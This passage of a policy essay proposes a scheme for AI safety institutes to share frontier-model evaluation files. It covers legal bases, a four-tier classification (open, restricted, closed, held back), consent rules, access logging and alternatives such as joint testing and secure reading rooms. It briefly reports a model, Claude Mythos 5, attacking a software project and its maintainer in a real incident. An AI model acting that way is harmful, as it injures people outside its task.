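|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first transfer | Shortest | Longer, since both sides must be ready | Longest |
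| Assessments needed to connect all ten members | 90 | 90, in 45 negotiations | 10 |
| Who sets the standard | The sender | Each sender, after bargaining | All members together |
| Main weakness | The recipient has little reason to cooperate | Members with little to trade wait longest | Members may be reluctant to fail a colleague |

Peer review would be the best form if the members were equally committed, but they aren't. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* mentions sharing results from domestic evaluations only "as appropriate", and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says the Network has weakened as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments. A standard that needs ten signatures might also be no stricter than the least careful member could accept.

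Reciprocal findings are a better place to start, especially if every pair of institutes uses the same questionnaire. Japan's institute could then read the UK institute's assessment of the EU AI Office and would only have to check what had changed since.

Britain and Canada are already moving towards closer exchange. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they plan to discuss frontier capabilities regularly, explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and work on standards that allow "recognition" of good security practice. Sensitive reporting can go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

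Using those channels is quick because they already exist. But it gives the intelligence services a central role in the exchange, even though a main purpose of an equivalence scheme would be to control what those services receive. It also leaves out the EU and five other members of the Network.

### The parts of a workable scheme

Each side would first need a law that permits the transfers. Britain could pass a short act making it a crime for UK AISI's staff to leak what developers and foreign partners give them, with an exception for transfers to approved institutes. Congress could let US CAISI share trade secrets with foreign institutes that it has certified, as the FDA can, and exempt the files CAISI receives from freedom-of-information requests. Congress would have to leave out the FDA's condition that the recipient could have obtained the information itself, because UK AISI would not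 meet it. The EU would need to extend Article 78(5) to cover public bodies that test models, and the EU would then need to conclude an arrangement with each partner. Until these laws exist, institutes could share commercial secrets with the developer's written consent, but the governments would still have to settle the security questions.

*AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, says that countries must take steps to reassure themselves that others will handle data securely, but does not say which steps. An assessor should at least establish:

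- what legal duty of secrecy the institute's staff have, and what happens to those who break it;
- whether courts, parliaments or members of the public can obtain the files;
- how well the buildings and computers resist intruders, which requires a visit;
- which agencies, units and contractors may read a file;
- whether an independent overseer can inspect all of them;
- whether the government has a stake in a competing developer.

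The assessor should publish the reasons for the finding and withhold only details that would help an attacker.

A finding should not open the whole file, because its parts carry such different risks. Thurnherr's three tiers are a useful basis, but they need a place for the most dangerous material and a rule for moving things between tiers. The scheme could use four:

- **Open:** scores, methods and their limitations, which any government may have.
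- **Restricted:** task descriptions, and transcripts without attack commands or personal details, for approved institutes.
- **Closed:** complete transcripts, solutions and developers' secrets, for named readers, with consent for each file.
- **Held back:** unpatched flaws and attacks that use them. Other governments receive only a warning and advice on protection.

Once a software maker has released a fix and users have had time to install it, the transcripts that exploit the flaw would move from "held back" to "closed". Thurnherr also expected any classification to need frequent changes as the Network and the institutes' powers developed.

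Governments have already started on the open tier. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that signed on 9 November. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository. Of the Network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed.

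An institute would need the originator's consent to pass on anything it received above the open tier. Each consent should cover one file, one recipient and one purpose, and silence should count as refusal. The only exception would be an urgent warning to protect life or essential services. The institute could then pass on the facts needed for protection without consent, but would have to tell the sender within, say, 24 hours.

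The recipient institute would log every time somebody opened, copied or searched a file. The log would have to cover access by AI models too, because nobody can read this much text unaided. If all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs were about as long as the median run, they would come to almost 900 million tokens. An official who searched them with another developer's model, on that developer's servers, would be sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor, so the institute would have to run the search on computers it controls.

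Developers should be able to veto the sharing of their own secrets, but not of embarrassing results. For the rest of the closed tier, UK AISI could give OpenAI ten working days to point out any secrets the institute had missed, and then decide whether to share the material. In practice, a developer that can refuse the next test has more influence than this suggests. It would help to name the approved institutes in the agreement when the company first grants access.

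Findings should expire after a few years unless the sender renews them, and the recipient should immediately report any relevant change in its laws or oversight. Suspension needs more thought, because it has been handled badly twice under the GDPR. Privacy Shield ended for everyone in a day, while the current finding for the United States stayed in force after the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) lost its quorum.

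The tiers allow a more gradual response. If the recipient's overseer stopped working for 30 days, transfers of closed material would pause automatically, so the pause would not depend on a minister who might prefer to avoid the decision. The recipient would lock the closed files it already held, and the sender could ask for their return. Transfers of restricted material might continue for another 90 days so that researchers could finish joint work, while open results and urgent warnings would continue without interruption.

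### From London to Brussels to Washington

Suppose this scheme is in force, OpenAI has agreed to it, and the AI Office asks for the Zero Energy file. The models exploited several flaws in real products, and one of those flaws, in a remote-access program, still has no fix. UK AISI has reported it to the program's maker. Later, the AI Office wants to forward the file to US CAISI.

| Part of the file | London to Brussels | Brussels to Washington |
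|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores and costs | All of it, with the note about the router | All of it; most is public |
| 2. Tasks with solutions | The network's design and objective, if SpecterOps agrees, and the solutions that use no unpatched flaw. The installable copy stays in London | The design, with British consent |
| 3. Full agent transcripts | Every run with attack commands and personal details removed, plus three complete runs | Only the pages that bear on a specific question, with British and OpenAI's consent |
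| 4. Undisclosed software vulnerabilities | A warning and advice on protection | Nothing; London warns Washington directly |
| 5. Data on testers and study participants | Masked individual results, without names | Group results only |
| 6. The developer's confidential information | Only what a reader needs to understand the transcripts, with OpenAI's consent | Nothing; US CAISI can ask OpenAI |

The installable copy of the network stays in London because developers could train models on a leaked copy. Those models' test results would then overstate how well they can break into unfamiliar systems.

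The AI Office should choose the three complete runs at random, since UK AISI might otherwise pick runs that support its own account, perhaps without meaning to. If the router mistake had decided the outcome of four of the 12 runs, a random sample of three would have about a 75% chance of including at least one of them. If it had decided only one, the chance would be 25%. If a chosen run used the flaw in the remote-access program, UK AISI would have to wait until the flaw was fixed before sharing that run.

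Personal data could legally go further than the table allows. British law treats the EU's institutions as adequate, and the adequacy decisions that the law firm Pinsent Masons describes cover transfers from the EU to Britain. But the AI Office doesn't need the testers' names to judge the test. Only group results go to Washington, because without a binding agreement the participants would have no enforceable rights there, and another American agency might identify them from coded records.

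The AI Office might have a good reason to involve US CAISI. For instance, it might compare the British transcripts with the report that OpenAI submitted under the Code of Practice, and conclude that the router mattered more than UK AISI had thought. It would need UK AISI's consent to quote the transcripts, OpenAI's consent to quote the report, and an arrangement with US CAISI under the amended Article 78(5).

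London could avoid some of this by sending the transcript pages directly to Washington, so that Brussels sends only its own analysis. If a scheme requires the originator's consent, forwarding a file is rarely much easier than asking the originator to send it. The institutes have even less need to share the developer's secrets, because all three deal with OpenAI directly. An institute in Nairobi or Canberra may have no direct relationship with OpenAI, and would depend much more on what the others sent.

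### Letting partners check a test without sending the file

Two institutes can run a test together, so that each produces its own data under its own law. In their 2024 memorandum, the American and British governments planned at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model and considered exchanging staff, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. But joint testing requires the developer to give both institutes access, and it can't help a government that learns about an interesting test only after it has been run.

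Seconded staff can examine older work. *Looking ahead* proposes that UK AISI and the AI Office jointly pay for researchers to rotate between them. A French researcher who spent a year in London could read the complete transcripts under British secrecy rules. On her return she could tell Paris whether the institute's work was sound, but not what the files contained. This costs little more than a salary and a security check, but Paris would have to rely on one person's judgement without seeing the evidence.

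In a secure reading room, several visitors can read a file and take away notes that the host has checked. They would need good search software for transcripts of this length, and the host can't control what they remember. Showing a developer's secret to a foreign official there is still legally a disclosure, and in the United States it can count as an export.

The fourth method is to run one institute's test on another's systems. The AI Office might ask UK AISI to correct the router's configuration, run GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy again and report the results. At the median price of $168 per run, another 12 runs would cost about $2,000 plus staff time. That would answer the question about the router better than months of reading, because it would show what the model does without the mistake. The AI Office would have to trust UK AISI to run the test properly, but it could check this by including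 some tasks whose results it already knew. OpenAI would also have to provide the model without safeguards again.

| Method | Speed | Cost | What the partner can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer under the scheme | Years to set up, then days | High at first | The recorded evidence, apart from what the sender removes |
| Joint testing | Months | High for each test | Its own results |
| Seconded staff | Weeks to months | Low | Almost everything, through one person |
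| Secure reading room | Weeks | Moderate | The parts that visitors have time to read |
| Running a partner's test | Days to weeks | Low for simulated tests | Answers to its own questions |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects that institutes will need secure systems for exchanging data and will not want many evaluations that produce the same evidence. Some repetition is valuable, though. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture" in which everybody uses the same methods and misses the same things. Repeating Zero Energy with one change would add more evidence than an exact repeat, which would mostly use up money.

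For simulated tests, an institute should usually run its partner's experiment before the partner sends a closed file. This works less well for real incidents. UK AISI could replay the scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project, but the replay would show what the model tends to do, not everything it did to the real maintainer. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* points out that aviation and drug safety use incident databases to improve their tests, and AI has no comparable system yet. Building one would require governments to share at least some original records.

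### Smaller members, outsiders and China

Reciprocal findings would favour governments that have evaluation files to trade. The United States would gain little from spending months on an inspection in Kenya, however good Kenya's rules were. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests tiers of membership, with established institutes at the core. This would be fair if a country could reach the core by passing an inspection, but much less fair if it needed a large budget or a frontier developer.

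Running tests on a partner's systems may suit smaller members best. Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the Network's exercise on agents, and could ask the UK to run similar tasks on an unreleased model. Kenya would get results about dangers that matter to Kenyans without having to protect confidential files. It would still depend on the UK, and *Safer together* warns that such dependence could be harmful if political tensions ended the cooperation. Training and secondments would reduce the dependence over time.

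Membership of the Network should not be a condition. Norway is not a member, but it signed the Paris Declaration and three days later agreed with Britain to deepen cooperation on AI security, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If Norway's arrangements passed the inspection, being outside the Network would be a poor reason to refuse to share a file with it.

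China is much harder to include. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) distinguishes standards for like-minded countries, such as safety thresholds, from those that could build trust in a group that includes both the United States and China, such as plans for responding to incidents. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2025) compared China with Britain, South Korea and Singapore and recommended a global safety benchmark. The study, funded by the Chinese AI company SenseTime, covered self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows, where sharing is less dangerous than it is for cyberattacks.

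Neither proposal would justify sending Beijing a closed transcript, and no American or British government is likely to send one. The formal reason for refusing would have to be access by the intelligence services, since China's secrecy rules for officials might well pass; the European Banking Authority accepted those of China's bank regulator. But the United States would also struggle to meet a criterion strict enough to exclude China on that ground, given the NSA's role in testing models, and Britain would have to explain what GCHQ receives through UK AISI. Governments could avoid the embarrassment by listing their allies instead. The scheme would be faster, but the inspections would mean very little, and countries like Kenya would have less reason to prepare for them.

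China could still receive the open tier and urgent warnings, since neither includes a transcript or an attack.
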